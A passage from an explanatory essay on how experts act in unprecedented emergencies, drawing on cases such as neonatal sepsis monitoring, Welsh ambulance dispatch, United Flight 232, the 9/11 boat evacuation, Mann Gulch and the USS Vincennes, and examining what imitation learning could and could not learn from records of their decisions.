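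In 2011 Moorman and colleagues published a randomized trial of the monitor in 3,003 infants with very low birth weight, in nine intensive care units. The monitor ran for every infant, but the staff saw the score for only half of them. Of the infants whose scores were displayed, 8.1 percent died, compared with 10.2 percent of the others, or about one fewer death for every 48 infants whose scores were displayed. The difference was barely statistically significant. The trial's main outcome, the number of days infants were alive and off a ventilator, did not improve significantly.

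This evidence still connects a cue to survival, which the interview studies do not. It doesn't show that the machine was better than the nurses, because nurses cared for the infants in both groups and the machine gave no treatment. Staff used a rising score to choose which infant to look at, then decided what was wrong. UVA Health's *Research Spotlight Early Sepsis Prediction for Neonates* describes the same division of labor in the group's continuing work, which combines heart rate with oxygen levels and displays live risk scores in the unit. The aim is for clinicians to reach the right infant sooner.

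Learning from outcomes also avoids the problem of tacit knowledge, because nobody has to explain what they know. But it requires many cases with known outcomes and a signal that some device already records. Both are available for newborn sepsis, but neither is available for an oil tank fire in a town that has never had one.

### Dispatchers, and information that never enters the record

Ambulance dispatch looks like a good candidate for imitation because the calls are already on a computer. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-person desk that covers all of Wales. The ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and responds to them in the ordinary way. The desk, usually staffed by a critical care clinician and an experienced allocator, picks out about 15 incidents a day that need a team able to provide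 intensive care at the scene. A researcher spent more than 50 hours in their workplace and another 22 recording their interactions in detail.

The two of them first decide which calls on the list to open, then which of those to investigate by listening in or phoning the scene, and finally where to send a team. The last decision depends on which teams are free and when the others will be. Wilson and colleagues found that this information was "currently stored only in human memory", along with the staff's predictions. The staff also kept track, in their heads or on paper, of which hospital was short of capacity that day and which team had started its shift with an equipment problem. They also knew the ambulance crews' actual skills and equipment, which often differed from what was documented.

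The call records would therefore show a dispatcher passing over a seriously injured patient, but not that the nearest team was stuck at another scene. An imitator trained on them might learn to disregard such injuries.

Much of this information is briefly spoken aloud. The two colleagues exchanged information about 22 times an hour on average, most often updates on the overall situation. In one busy hour, 20 of their 24 exchanges about the overall situation were updates that nobody had asked for. A microphone might record much of this, but not the pointing, the glances at a shared screen or the notes on paper. Asking the staff to type it all in would distract them from patients.

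The calls also contain cues that a computer already stores. If a caller reports a choking child and a baby is crying in the background, the clinician will ask whether that baby is the patient, since a child who can cry can breathe. The recording includes the crying, but nothing in it marks the sound as the reason for the question. Staff doubted that an algorithm could ask such questions in real time. Nobody tested this, and better language models may settle the doubt. Better models would not help, however, when only the dispatcher knows that a team is about to become free.

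Even the correct decision for a call is uncertain. Staff open more calls on quiet days than on busy ones, so the same call can be worth opening one day and not another. Hospital records don't reliably show which dispatches were correct either. If a patient dies before the team can do anything, the data show a dispatch with no critical care given, as they would for an unnecessary one. If the desk sends no team to someone a team could have helped, the service's routine data rarely show it. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers' own judgment is the best available source of training labels, and they propose showing a score beside each call to help staff decide which to open.

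### Three kinds of missing cue

Some of the cues that the nurses and dispatchers relied on are recorded in demonstrations but not labeled, such as the crying on the phone line or a heart rate that has stopped varying. A learner may find these cues if it has enough cases and some way to tell which patterns matter. Interviews with experts can shorten the search, and some researchers train machines directly on experts' gaze or spoken reasons.

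Experts perceive other cues that go unrecorded, such as the color of an infant who is not on camera, or the spongy roof on the fire commanders' list. To record these cues, someone has to install a sensor or write the observation down, and must first know that the cue matters. The interviews are most useful for identifying which cues matter.

Experts infer the remaining cues from experience. A quiet baby worries a nurse who knows that this baby is usually restless at this hour. A dispatcher estimates from long practice that a team will be free in ten minutes. No sensor can detect either judgment directly, but a system might learn to make similar judgments if it could follow the same infant or team over time and learn what normally happens next.

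The difference also affects when a system can detect that it should defer. A monitor that records an unusual heart rate can alert a nurse even if the pattern resembles nothing in its training. If the baby has turned gray but the heart rate is normal, the monitor can't detect the problem, so a person has to be looking at the baby.

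## Flight 232 and the 2001 response in New York: two improvisations and what was learned from them

When United Airlines Flight 232 lost its flight controls on July 19, 1989, its pilots called for help, but nobody had a procedure to give them, so they had to improvise. Boat captains and emergency managers in New York also had to improvise on September 11, 2001. Both cases are well documented, so we can check how much of each response was new and what other people, or machines, could learn from it.

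### Steering with two throttles

Flight 232 was a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 carrying 296 people, with one engine under each wing and a third in the tail. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traces the accident to a titanium disk in the tail engine, which broke apart at 37,000 feet. Fragments cut the pipes of two of the three hydraulic systems, and the failure tore away parts of the third. A DC-10 needs hydraulic pressure to move the control surfaces on its wings and tail, and it has no manual backup. Within about a minute, the pilots could not move any of these surfaces.

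The second officer saw that the hydraulic gauges were at zero. The airplane entered a descending right turn, and the first officer, who was flying, said he could not control it. The captain tried his own controls, but they had no effect. Then he reduced the thrust of the left engine, and the wings began to level.

This worked because uneven thrust swings the nose toward the engine producing less thrust. The wings are swept back and angled upward, so the airplane also banks in that direction, and a banked airplane turns. More thrust on both engines makes it climb, and less makes it descend.

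The hard part was timing the changes in thrust. An airplane tends to return to the speed for which its tail is set. If it flies slower than that, the wings lift too little, so it sinks and gains speed. It then overshoots the set speed, climbs and slows down again. Pilots normally stop this cycle, called the phugoid, with the elevator (the movable part of the tail) without noticing it. On Flight 232 one cycle took about 60 seconds. A standard approximation, π√2·V/g, where V is the airplane's speed and g is the acceleration of gravity, gives about 50 seconds at the speed at which Flight 232 landed. Small changes in thrust can damp the cycle if they come at the right moment, but a maneuver by thrust alone could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its effect, a third to two thirds of a cycle. If a pilot adds thrust when the nose drops, the effect may come when the airplane is already climbing and make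 the next swing larger.

An off-duty DC-10 instructor in first class offered to help. He looked at the wings from the cabin and then, at the captain's request, took over the throttles. He worked them with two hands because the damaged airplane kept pulling to the right and the engines needed different settings. This left the captain and first officer free to keep trying the flight controls, talk to air traffic control and plan the approach. The second officer dumped fuel and went back to inspect the tail. A controller gave them headings toward the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, and kept them away from the city. The controller had intended them to land on a 9,000-foot runway, but they came out of their last turn facing a closed 6,600-foot one. The captain decided to land on the closed runway because left turns were so difficult.

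The crew also radioed United's maintenance center in San Francisco for expert help, but the staff there could tell them nothing they did not already know. Fifteen minutes before the landing, the airline's engineers were still assembling. The crew of Flight 232 had 44 minutes, and no specialist in their problem existed, whereas the chiefs at the burning oil tanks had days to find specialists who had fought such fires.

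The instructor judged the approach by the airspeed indicator and the view of the ground. He also knew from approaches without flaps that he would have to control the descent with power. The main obstacle to learning from this flight was coverage rather than tacit knowledge, since instruments and cameras could record nearly all of these cues. The crew had practiced nothing closer than the loss of two hydraulic systems with the third still working. The manufacturer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airline had all considered losing all three too unlikely to need a procedure.

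In the last 20 seconds the airplane was flying at 215 knots, far too fast for a normal landing, and sinking at 1,620 feet per minute. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose and the right wing dropped. At that rate of descent the crew had less than four seconds left, so no change in thrust could take effect in time. The wing tip struck the runway, and the airplane broke up and burned. The official count is 111 deaths, which excludes a passenger who died 31 days after the crash, and 184 people survived.

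### A maneuver that nobody could train

The investigators wanted to know whether airlines could teach other crews to do better. They programmed a DC-10 simulator to behave like the damaged airplane and checked it against data from the flight recorder. Then they asked airline captains, instructors and production test pilots, all qualified on the DC-10, to fly it using only the two wing engines.

The pilots could control the speed, direction, sink rate or point of touchdown separately, but it was virtually impossible to control them all at once. Landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event". The NTSB concluded that training would not help and that nobody could have landed the damaged airplane successfully on a runway. It also found that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

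The simulator pilots could not demonstrate a reliable landing, so their runs would have been poor training data for an imitation learner. DAgger would not have helped either, because no expert could have labeled those runs with the right actions. The only real demonstration was a single flight that ended in a crash, and its throttle settings were specific to that airplane. The instructor was constantly correcting a pull to the right, so a policy that copied his settings on an undamaged airplane would steer it to the left.

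The trials reproduced only the Sioux City failure and tested only what human pilots could do with the throttles. They did not establish whether the airplane was physically capable of landing safely under some better form of control.

### A computer that flew by thrust alone

NASA engineers took up that possibility in the early 1990s, which led to the propulsion-controlled aircraft system. The pilot specifies where the airplane should go, and a computer sets the engine thrust. According to Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files*, the engineer Bill Burcham sketched the idea on a napkin on his way to a meeting with McDonnell Douglas.

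Burcham, Burken and colleagues (1997), in *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System*, describe a version for the MD-11, the successor to the DC-10. It required only new software in the airplane's existing computers. The pilot used the ordinary autopilot knobs to choose a heading and a rate of climb or descent. The computer combined these commands with measurements of what the airplane was doing and adjusted the thrust accordingly. Engineers call this a feedback controller. For climbing and descending, a much simplified version would be:

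ΔT = k(γ\* − γ) − d·γ̇

Here ΔT is the change in thrust, γ\* is the flight angle the pilot has asked for, γ is the actual angle, and γ̇ is how fast the actual angle is changing. The engineers choose the constants k and d. If the pilot wants to descend at 3 degrees and the airplane is descending at only 1, γ\* − γ is −2 and the computer reduces thrust. The last term damps the phugoid by reducing thrust while the path is still curving upward and adding thrust while it is curving downward. For a right turn, the computer increases the left engine's thrust and reduces the right engine's.

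On August 29, 1995, the test pilot Gordon Fullerton used the system to land an MD-11, which NASA describes as the first landing of a transport aircraft under engine power only. Warwick writes in FlightGlobal that the landings were smooth and that the computer varied each engine's thrust by at most about a fifth of its nominal value. He gives a typical response time of 2 seconds, compared with the NTSB's 20 to 40. Presumably the airplane begins to respond after 2 seconds, while a complete correction takes much longer. According to NASA, a pilot would need extensive practice and intense concentration to do the same by hand, because the engines respond slowly and the forces are small. The computer controls the same slow engines, but it can measure the flight path continuously and make many small corrections at the right moments.

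The engineers built a rule from their understanding of how thrust affects an airplane's path, instead of copying the crew's throttle movements. Most of that understanding predated the accident. Such a rule can work in states that no pilot has demonstrated, but only if the airplane still follows the same dynamics. The MD-11 was undamaged, so the 1995 landing does not prove that the system would have saved Flight 232, which had a damaged tail and constantly pulled to the right. The successful test also did not put the system into service. Defense Daily's *System Enables Safe Landings With Total Failure of Normal Flight Controls* quotes a later appeal to the US government to certify it for airliners and pay for it.

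### Leaving Manhattan by boat

Engineers can write down the physics of steering a plane by thrust, but there is nothing comparable for a city's response to an attack, so anyone who wants to learn from it has to study what people did. According to the University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk*, James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf of the university's Disaster Research Center arrived in New York on September 13, 2001, and stayed for two months. The center's researchers spent more than 750 hours observing planning meetings, supply depots, checkpoints and the emergency operations center.

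The attack on the World Trade Center left many people stranded at the southern end of Manhattan, with water on three sides. Boats evacuated them within about ten hours. The lowest credible estimate is 300,000 people, and the highest, from the Coast Guard, is 500,000. Mulvaney, writing for History.com, counts roughly 800 mariners on at least 150 vessels. The Coast Guard called for "all available boats" at 10:45 a.m., when some boats had already been working for nearly two hours.

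No plan existed for evacuating Manhattan by water. In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf report that one Coast Guard officer called the operation "ad hoc", while another saw it as an extension of the existing plan for a catastrophic search and rescue, such as a ferry accident with thousands of victims. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the crews already knew how to handle their boats, where they could dock and how to load passengers, but the scale, destinations and organization were new. Most boat operators had never heard of the Coast Guard's plans.

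The two researchers later interviewed 100 participants for a book, and Power & Motoryacht's *Excerpt from American Dunkirk* includes several of their stories. One dinner cruise captain was short of crew, so he took on the owner of a sailing boat and a couple of foreign tourists who had never worked on a vessel. The dinner cruise company's boats had bright lights and food for the day's canceled cruises, so by evening they served as a treatment area and a canteen for rescuers. The harbor pilots' boat, which was helping to direct traffic, also supplied fuel to fire trucks.

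The Coast Guard's decision about passenger limits is the most instructive for imitation learning. Every passenger vessel has a certificate stating how many people it may carry. On September 11 the Coast Guard let its waterfront inspectors use their judgment and allow more. Michael Day, the lieutenant who coordinated the boats with the harbor pilots, remembered being very apprehensive because some boats were low in the water. He asked himself how he would explain on television that he had slowed the evacuation because of a rule, and decided it was better to say yes.

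Records of ordinary days would presumably show inspectors enforcing the certificate's passenger limit. Refusing passengers on those days does little harm because they can wait for the next boat. An imitator trained on such records could learn the limit perfectly and still apply it on September 11, when leaving people on the shore might have been more dangerous than overloading a boat. To recognize that the usual action had become wrong, a system would need to know what the limit is for and what happens to the people turned away, and neither appears in a record of boats and passenger counts. A camera could capture the height of a boat in the water, but on ordinary days that height would rarely affect the decision.

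### Rebuilding the operations center

The city's emergency operations center was in 7 World Trade Center, which the staff evacuated before it collapsed. They worked from temporary sites, including the Police Academy library, and then moved to Pier 92, a cruise-ship pier on the Hudson River. The city had already chosen the pier for a bioterrorism exercise scheduled for September 12. The staff brought in computers, fax machines, desks and carpet.

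The old center had mapping equipment, but at the pier mapping grew into a large production operation. The streets around the site had changed so much that even New Yorkers lost their way, and responders needed to know where to find command posts, supplies and washing stations. Students, professors, city specialists and staff from a software company produced the maps. They soon had a customer service desk and then an online system to track orders.

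| Part of the response | What people reused | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation by boat | Vessels, seamanship, knowledge of the harbor, parts of rescue plans | Clearing lower Manhattan by water, with whichever boats arrived |
| Operations center | Working relationships between agencies, a pier already chosen for an exercise | The site and the much larger number of agencies |
| Maps | Mapping software and trained specialists | A service that made maps to order for responders |
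| Access control | Earlier systems of identification badges | Photo badges coded for particular areas, which the staff revised over several weeks |

In all four rows, people mostly recombined familiar parts, which required knowing what each part could do and who had it. In *Improvising Disaster in the City of Jazz*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Wachtendorf and Kendra attribute much of the quick recovery of New York's operations center to earlier planning. There was no contingency plan for losing the building, but the agencies had worked together on exercises and on preparations for the year 2000 computer problem, so they shared an idea of what an operations center was supposed to do. An imitator with only the written plans would lack this experience.

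The improvisers could also get in one another's way. The city limited how many badges contractors got, and some supervisors did not have enough for their crews. One described how 20 workers would enter a building with their badges, then one of them would carry all the badges out and use them to bring in 19 more. This got the work done, but it defeated the purpose of the badges at a site where officials still feared another attack. Kendra and Wachtendorf note that one group's creative solution becomes part of the situation that everyone else has to deal with.

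### A program that improvises

If most improvisation recombines known parts, a computer might be able to do some of it. In *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management*, Mendonça and Wallace (2007) began with research on jazz, where musicians depart from a familiar tune as they play. They developed a theory of how emergency managers improvise and wrote it as executable code.

In the theory's first stage, responders recognize that no planned procedure applies, or that they cannot carry out the right one. In the second, they assemble a new procedure, with little time to revise it. The theory therefore covers cases in which a recognition-primed decision produces no usable action.

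In *Cognitive-level Support for Improvisation in Emergency Response*, Mendonça, Hu and Gu describe a version of the program built in ACT-R, a software framework that limits memory and reasoning in psychologically plausible ways. During a simulated fire on a cargo ship with an oil spill, a coordinator and representatives of four emergency services decide which resources to send. The program takes their planned course of action and proposes an alternative that serves the same goal.

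In the worked example, the plan is to send a pumper truck from site B to collect another resource at site G and then take both to the fire. The program finds that the truck's state is "busy", so the plan cannot go ahead. It then searches for other resources in the same broad group, in this case vehicles, that are free and have a driver. It finds three ambulances, a helicopter and another pumper truck at site E.

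To choose among them, the program compares each with the original truck on five equally weighted features: kind of object, group, the service it belongs to, site and the goals it can serve. The second pumper truck matches on everything except site. The helicopter matches on group and goals, since it can also help fight fires and rescue people. The ambulances match only on group. The program calculates similarity by spreading activation, a method in which each shared feature makes an item easier to retrieve from memory. The second truck scores highest, so the program substitutes it for the first in the plan. If no vehicle with a driver had been free, the program would have looked for one without a driver and sent a driver too.

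Replacing one pumper truck with another is a very modest improvisation. Mendonça and colleagues mention bolder ones, such as using fire trucks as mobile showers after a chemical accident. Their program would have trouble with many of the substitutions people made in New York because it searches only within one group of resources. For example, it could not replace a fuel truck with a pilot boat, because vehicles and boats are in different groups. People also handle the harder part of the first stage in the simulation, which is deciding when to depart from the plan. The program can detect that a truck is busy, but it does not check whether the original plan made sense.

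Unlike behavior cloning, the program has an explicit record of what each resource is for, so it can propose a substitution that no one has demonstrated. However, its designers had to enter this record by hand, and it covers only the uses they thought of. The record would not have helped the lieutenant on the highway overpass, who needed to know whether a ladder belt would hold a slender woman without a coat.

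The example shows that the program runs and gives a sensible answer in one case. Mendonça and colleagues propose to compare its reasoning with that of people who face the same blocked plan. This would be a real test, but they say the work is still under way and report no results. For now, they expect such support to be limited to simulated situations. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *AOC* describes a larger project that ran from 2006 to 2011 and set out to build and evaluate a model using data from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the World Trade Center attack.

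### The improvisations that nobody retells

Such cases can lead readers to overestimate how well experts generally improvise, because people are more likely to retell an improvisation that worked. Suppose that 100 crews improvise and 20 succeed. If 16 of the successes and 8 of the 80 failures become well-known stories, two thirds of the stories will be about successes, although four fifths of the attempts failed. The same caution applies to *Planning to improvise*, which cites decades of research on the importance of improvisation to effective emergency responses and concludes that planners should encourage creativity.

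Definitions can have the same effect. Kendra and Wachtendorf adopt a definition of creativity from business research that requires a solution to be both new and effective. This suits their aim of describing how creative responses come about, and they do discuss the difficulties these responses caused. But the definition excludes attempts that were new but useless, so we cannot use a collection of creative responses to estimate how often new ideas work.

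The mere presence of improvisation also cannot explain why a response succeeded. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* cites Tierney's argument that an event that does not require improvisation is probably not a disaster. If so, people improvise in badly managed disasters too. A useful comparison would cover many similar emergencies, with every departure from procedure recorded and the outcomes counted.

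Wachtendorf and Kendra's essay on Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, at least considers a response that went badly. They blame inflexibility for many of the failures. For instance, drivers of trucks loaded with ice reached their destinations and then called the head office for instructions instead of unloading. Deferring did harm here, because people were waiting for the ice and the head office was slow to help. But the essay relies on early newspaper accounts, as Wachtendorf and Kendra acknowledge. The reasoning may also be circular if observers describe the parts of a response that went well as improvisation and the parts that went badly as a failure to improvise.

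Aviation has a better record of its failures, because investigators examine serious accidents whether or not the crew did anything admirable. The NTSB looked for earlier cases in which large airliners had lost hydraulic control. In 1971 and 1981, two airliners each lost three of their four hydraulic systems. Both landed safely because their designers had provided spare systems and one still worked. In 1985, a Boeing 747 lost all four over Japan. Its crew tried to steer with uneven thrust, as Flight 232's crew later did. Both airplanes crashed, and more than 500 people died on the 747.

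A system trained on demonstrations from famous crises may learn that departing from procedure usually works. Day's decision about the passenger limits would be included as an example of good judgment, but if one of the overloaded boats had capsized, the same decision, based on the same cues, would be in an accident report.

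## The Mann Gulch fire and the USS Vincennes: when experience fails in a new situation

Trained people sometimes misread a situation as a familiar one and act on that reading. In 1949 a wildfire in Mann Gulch, a small valley in Montana, killed 13 firefighters who had thought it was routine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Researchers and investigators later reconstructed both events minute by minute, so we can compare what the crews believed with what was happening.

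### The last minutes in Mann Gulch

The crew were smokejumpers, who parachute to remote fires while the fires are still small. Fifteen of them, including the foreman, Wagner Dodge, landed at about 4 p.m. on August 5. Their radio broke when its parachute failed to open. Weick (1993) explains in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* that they expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by 10:00 the next morning. Robert Sallee, who survived, looked at the fire on the ridge and decided it wasn't bad.

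Several cues contradicted this. It was 97 degrees in nearby Helena, where the wind had changed direction and strengthened. At the mouth of the gulch, a ranger estimated gusts of 40 miles per hour. Dodge scouted ahead and met James Harrison, a guard who had been fighting the fire alone. Dodge feared that the thick forest was a death trap and had the crew move away from it. But he and Harrison then stopped to eat, and one jumper photographed the fire. Weick suggests that the men took one another's calm as a sign that the fire was not serious.

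In *Mann Gulch Fire*, the fire scientist Rothermel (1993) used survivors' accounts, mathematical models of how fire spreads and distances on the ground to reconstruct what followed.

| Time (p.m.) | The crew | The fire |
|---|---|---|
| About 5:30 | Walk down the gulch toward the river, where they expect to be safe | Burning embers start new fires ahead of them |
| 5:45 | See fire across their route and turn back | 150 to 200 yards away |
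| 5:45 to 5:53 | Cover 450 yards uphill at 170 feet per minute | Reaches 170 to 280 feet per minute as trees give way to grass |
| 5:53 | Drop their heavy tools on Dodge's order | 75 to 100 yards behind |
| 5:53 to 5:55 | Cover 240 yards at 360 feet per minute | 360 to 610 feet per minute |
| 5:55 | Dodge lights a second fire in the grass and calls the men into the burned patch | 50 yards behind |
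| 5:55 to 5:57 | The others run on | 600 to 750 feet per minute; catches the slowest at about 5:56 and the last four a minute later |

Dodge wanted to burn off the grass so that the main fire would have no fuel there. According to Wikipedia's article *Mann Gulch Fire*, he told the review board that he had never heard of anyone doing this, but it had seemed "logical". He lay down in the ashes, but nobody joined him. In a statement quoted by Wildfire Today, he recalled that hot gusts almost lifted him off the ground but did not burn him.

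Sallee and Walter Rumsey thought the second fire was meant to shield them. They ran up its right side and escaped through a crack in the rock wall near the top of the slope. William Hellman, the second in command, ran up the left side, between the two fires, and died of his burns the next day.

### How much time the crew had

Weick argues that the crew lost their shared understanding of the situation and their roles at the same time. Normally the foreman led and the second in command walked at the rear, repeating his orders. While Dodge was scouting, Hellman led and nobody took his place at the rear. Later, the order to drop their tools made the men doubt that they were still a fire crew. When Dodge then called them into the burned patch, they no longer treated his call as a foreman's order and thought he had "gone nuts".

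Rothermel's timing supports only part of this explanation. The main fire reached Dodge's patch about 30 seconds after he lit it, and Rothermel estimates that the men paused there for 15 seconds at most. Even a close-knit crew might not have understood such a strange instruction in that time. Searchers found all the dropped tools within a 100-foot circle, so the men were still together and obeying Dodge two minutes before they ran past him, and if their roles collapsed, it happened very late. Weick's account of how the men felt when they dropped their tools is an inference, since most of them did not survive.

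The mistaken belief that this was a 10:00 fire explains more, because the crew lost the most time while the danger still looked moderate. They were slowest on the first leg of their retreat, when they still carried packs and tools. Covering those 450 yards at the speed they reached on the next leg would have saved about four minutes. From the place where Dodge lit his fire, Sallee and Rumsey had to climb only 100 to 140 yards to the rock wall. Nobody knows whether the whole crew could have kept up the faster pace in that heat.

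These times are uncertain. Rothermel relied on Harrison's watch, which stopped at 5:56, but Weick reports that another recovered watch read 5:42 and that an investigator persuaded three witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. An earlier time of death could change the estimate of how long the crew had after turning back, but fire still moves faster through dry grass on a windy slope than a person can run uphill.

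The grass may have been the most important cue the crew missed. According to Weick, firefighters later learned that grass fires east of the Continental Divide behave differently from timber fires to the west. The crew came from Missoula, west of the Divide, so most of their experience was probably with timber. A camera would have recorded the grass clearly, but a policy trained on timber fires would not have learned to treat it as a warning.

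By 1985 training covered this kind of emergency much more fully. That year a far more intense fire in Idaho trapped 73 firefighters, and all of them survived. They had cleared large safety zones in advance, carried reflective shelters and practiced what to do. Preparation has not ended such disasters, however, and a 2013 fire in Arizona killed 19 firefighters. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) revisits Weick's account after that fire.

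### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Two of the ship's missiles hit the airplane seven minutes later. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the radar data recorded by the ship's computers with what the crew remembered.

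| Cue | What the ship's systems recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only a code of the type that airliners send, though military aircraft can send it too | Also a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from the center | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

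The fighter code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but his equipment stayed set to receive replies from the airport area for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals were traveling unusually far that day, so it could have picked up a reply from a military airplane on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14. Within about a minute, a colleague had labeled the airplane an F-14 on the large display, and the ship's senior air-defense officer had reported an Iranian F-14 to headquarters, without the word "possible". Another officer then jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this.

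The large display could not show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at each console. One operator kept calling out that the airplane was descending, although his own readout would have shown it climbing. The air-defense officer had the same figures but passed on the report without checking them. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story reject or distort data that do not fit it. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that the operator confused altitude with distance, which was falling. They could not establish which explanation was right.

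Several of the crew also misremembered the airplane's altitude. They recalled 7,800 feet at about the time of the launch, but the airplane had climbed past that height well before then. The investigators concluded that one of them was remembering its altitude from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling toward the sea.

Rogers also relied on cues that were accurate but were weak evidence of an attack. The airplane was flying toward his ship and did not answer warnings. But the Vincennes was almost under the middle of the airway, so an airliner would have flown toward it too. The warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft they were addressed to, and the pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the frequency they were sent on. A cue is evidence of an attack only to the extent that an attacker is more likely to produce it than an airliner is. The climb and the identification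 code were better evidence, but the crew got both wrong.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. The head of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have changed the decision, because an unidentified airplane was still approaching during a battle. All of them thought Rogers had acted reasonably given what he was told.

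### Why training did not prevent the mistake

The Vincennes had the navy's highest rating for training. Its crew had practiced against small boats, missiles and terrorist aircraft, and in at least one exercise they had to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic. But they had never been in combat, and they had missed two exercises designed for the region because they departed early.

They also had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, there were intelligence warnings of an attack around the July 4 holiday, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship by mistake. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region every week, but crews hardly ever had to decide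 whether one of them was a threat.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same airplane. Two of the frigate's crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Their captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that the airplane was no threat, partly because it emitted no military radar signals and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. According to the US Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the airplane had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The captain's decision was easier than Rogers's because the airplane was not flying straight at his ship and he was not exchanging fire with gunboats, but the available cues were still good enough for a correct judgment.

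Before firing, Rogers told his superior that he intended to shoot, and the superior agreed on condition that he first warn the airplane. But the superior had no live radar data and knew only what the Vincennes's crew had told him. Deferring could have helped if Rogers had asked someone with independent information, such as the crew of the Sides.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

The Vincennes disaster led the US Navy to start a research program on decisions under stress. It also helped bring together researchers who study experts at work, among them Gary Klein. Klein compared his views with those of Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails. They agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions. First, the environment must contain stable links between cues that people can perceive and what happens next. Second, the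 expert must have had enough practice to learn those links, with quick and clear feedback.

Practice with misleading feedback can make judgment worse. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and confirmed his predictions.

The first condition can hold in an unprecedented situation, because cues may predict outcomes reliably even if nobody present has learned to interpret them. At Mann Gulch, the grass, slope and wind were valid signs of how fast the fire would spread, but the crew lacked practice with them. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

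On the Vincennes, both conditions were in doubt. The investigators wrote that no navy can assess the intentions of an aircraft in flight. Feedback was probably also poor, since a crew that warns off an airplane seldom learns whether the pilot meant to attack.

Nobody can have practiced an unprecedented situation as a whole, so the second condition can hold only for its familiar parts, and the expert has to know which parts those are. Kahneman and Klein consider it a mark of real expertise to notice that a case fits no known type. But they also find that people are poor at telling their good intuitions from their bad ones, and that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. On the Vincennes, three others supported the operator who reported a descent, but it is unclear whether any of them had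 reached that conclusion independently, so all four reports may have repeated the same mistake.

### Adaptive experts and familiar solutions

In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine from adaptive expertise. According to Global Cognition's summary, routine experts solve problems with procedures they have used many times, while adaptive experts can also invent new procedures. To do so, they need to understand why the usual procedures work, so they can predict what an untried one will do.

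Dodge looks like an adaptive expert because he worked out in seconds that burned grass could protect him, but he may also have been lucky. He reportedly lit his fire with book matches, which rarely stay alight in a strong wind. Rothermel suggests that rising hot air from the main fire had briefly blocked the wind. If the matches had gone out, Dodge would probably have died, and nobody would use him as an example of adaptive expertise. A fairer test would give many experts the same problem and make sure their usual solution is not the best one.

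Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet published such a test in 2008. They asked strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position that contained a well-known five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one. Many players found only the five-move checkmate. When the researchers altered the position so that the well-known pattern no longer worked, players of similar strength found the three-move win. The familiar solution had kept the experts from seeing the better one, reducing their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker.

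The researchers also tracked the players' eye movements. Players who had found the familiar solution said, and believed, that they were looking for a better one, but without realizing it they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

Chess has clear rules, valid cues and plenty of feedback, so this fixation can occur even when both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold. It also shows a drawback of the fire commanders' habit of taking the first option that seems workable, although commanders often have no time to look for a better one. The strongest chess players were the least affected, so more expertise did not make the problem worse. The mistake did little harm to the players, since both solutions won the game.

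### What an imitator would copy

A policy trained on the Vincennes incident as a demonstration would learn to fire on a climbing airliner if the record contained the radar data, but on a descending F-14 if it contained the crew's reports. Firing on the F-14 looks like sound judgment, and nothing in that record would reveal that the reports were false. The public heard the crew's version first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs initially said that the airplane was diving and outside its normal air corridor.

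Training can also turn an error that many experts share into a confident policy. At Mann Gulch, 15 of the 16 men ran and one lay down in the ashes. Treat them as 16 demonstrations of the same situation (a simplification, since the four who got farthest may not have seen Dodge's fire). Let p be the probability that the policy assigns to running. The usual loss for behavior cloning is then

−15 log p − log(1 − p),

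which is smallest when p = 15/16, or about 94 percent. This number measures how many of the demonstrators ran, and contains no information about whether running was a good idea. Imitation can average out mistakes that experts make at random, which is how Goldberg's formulas did better than the clinicians they copied, but it preserves the mistakes that experts have in common.

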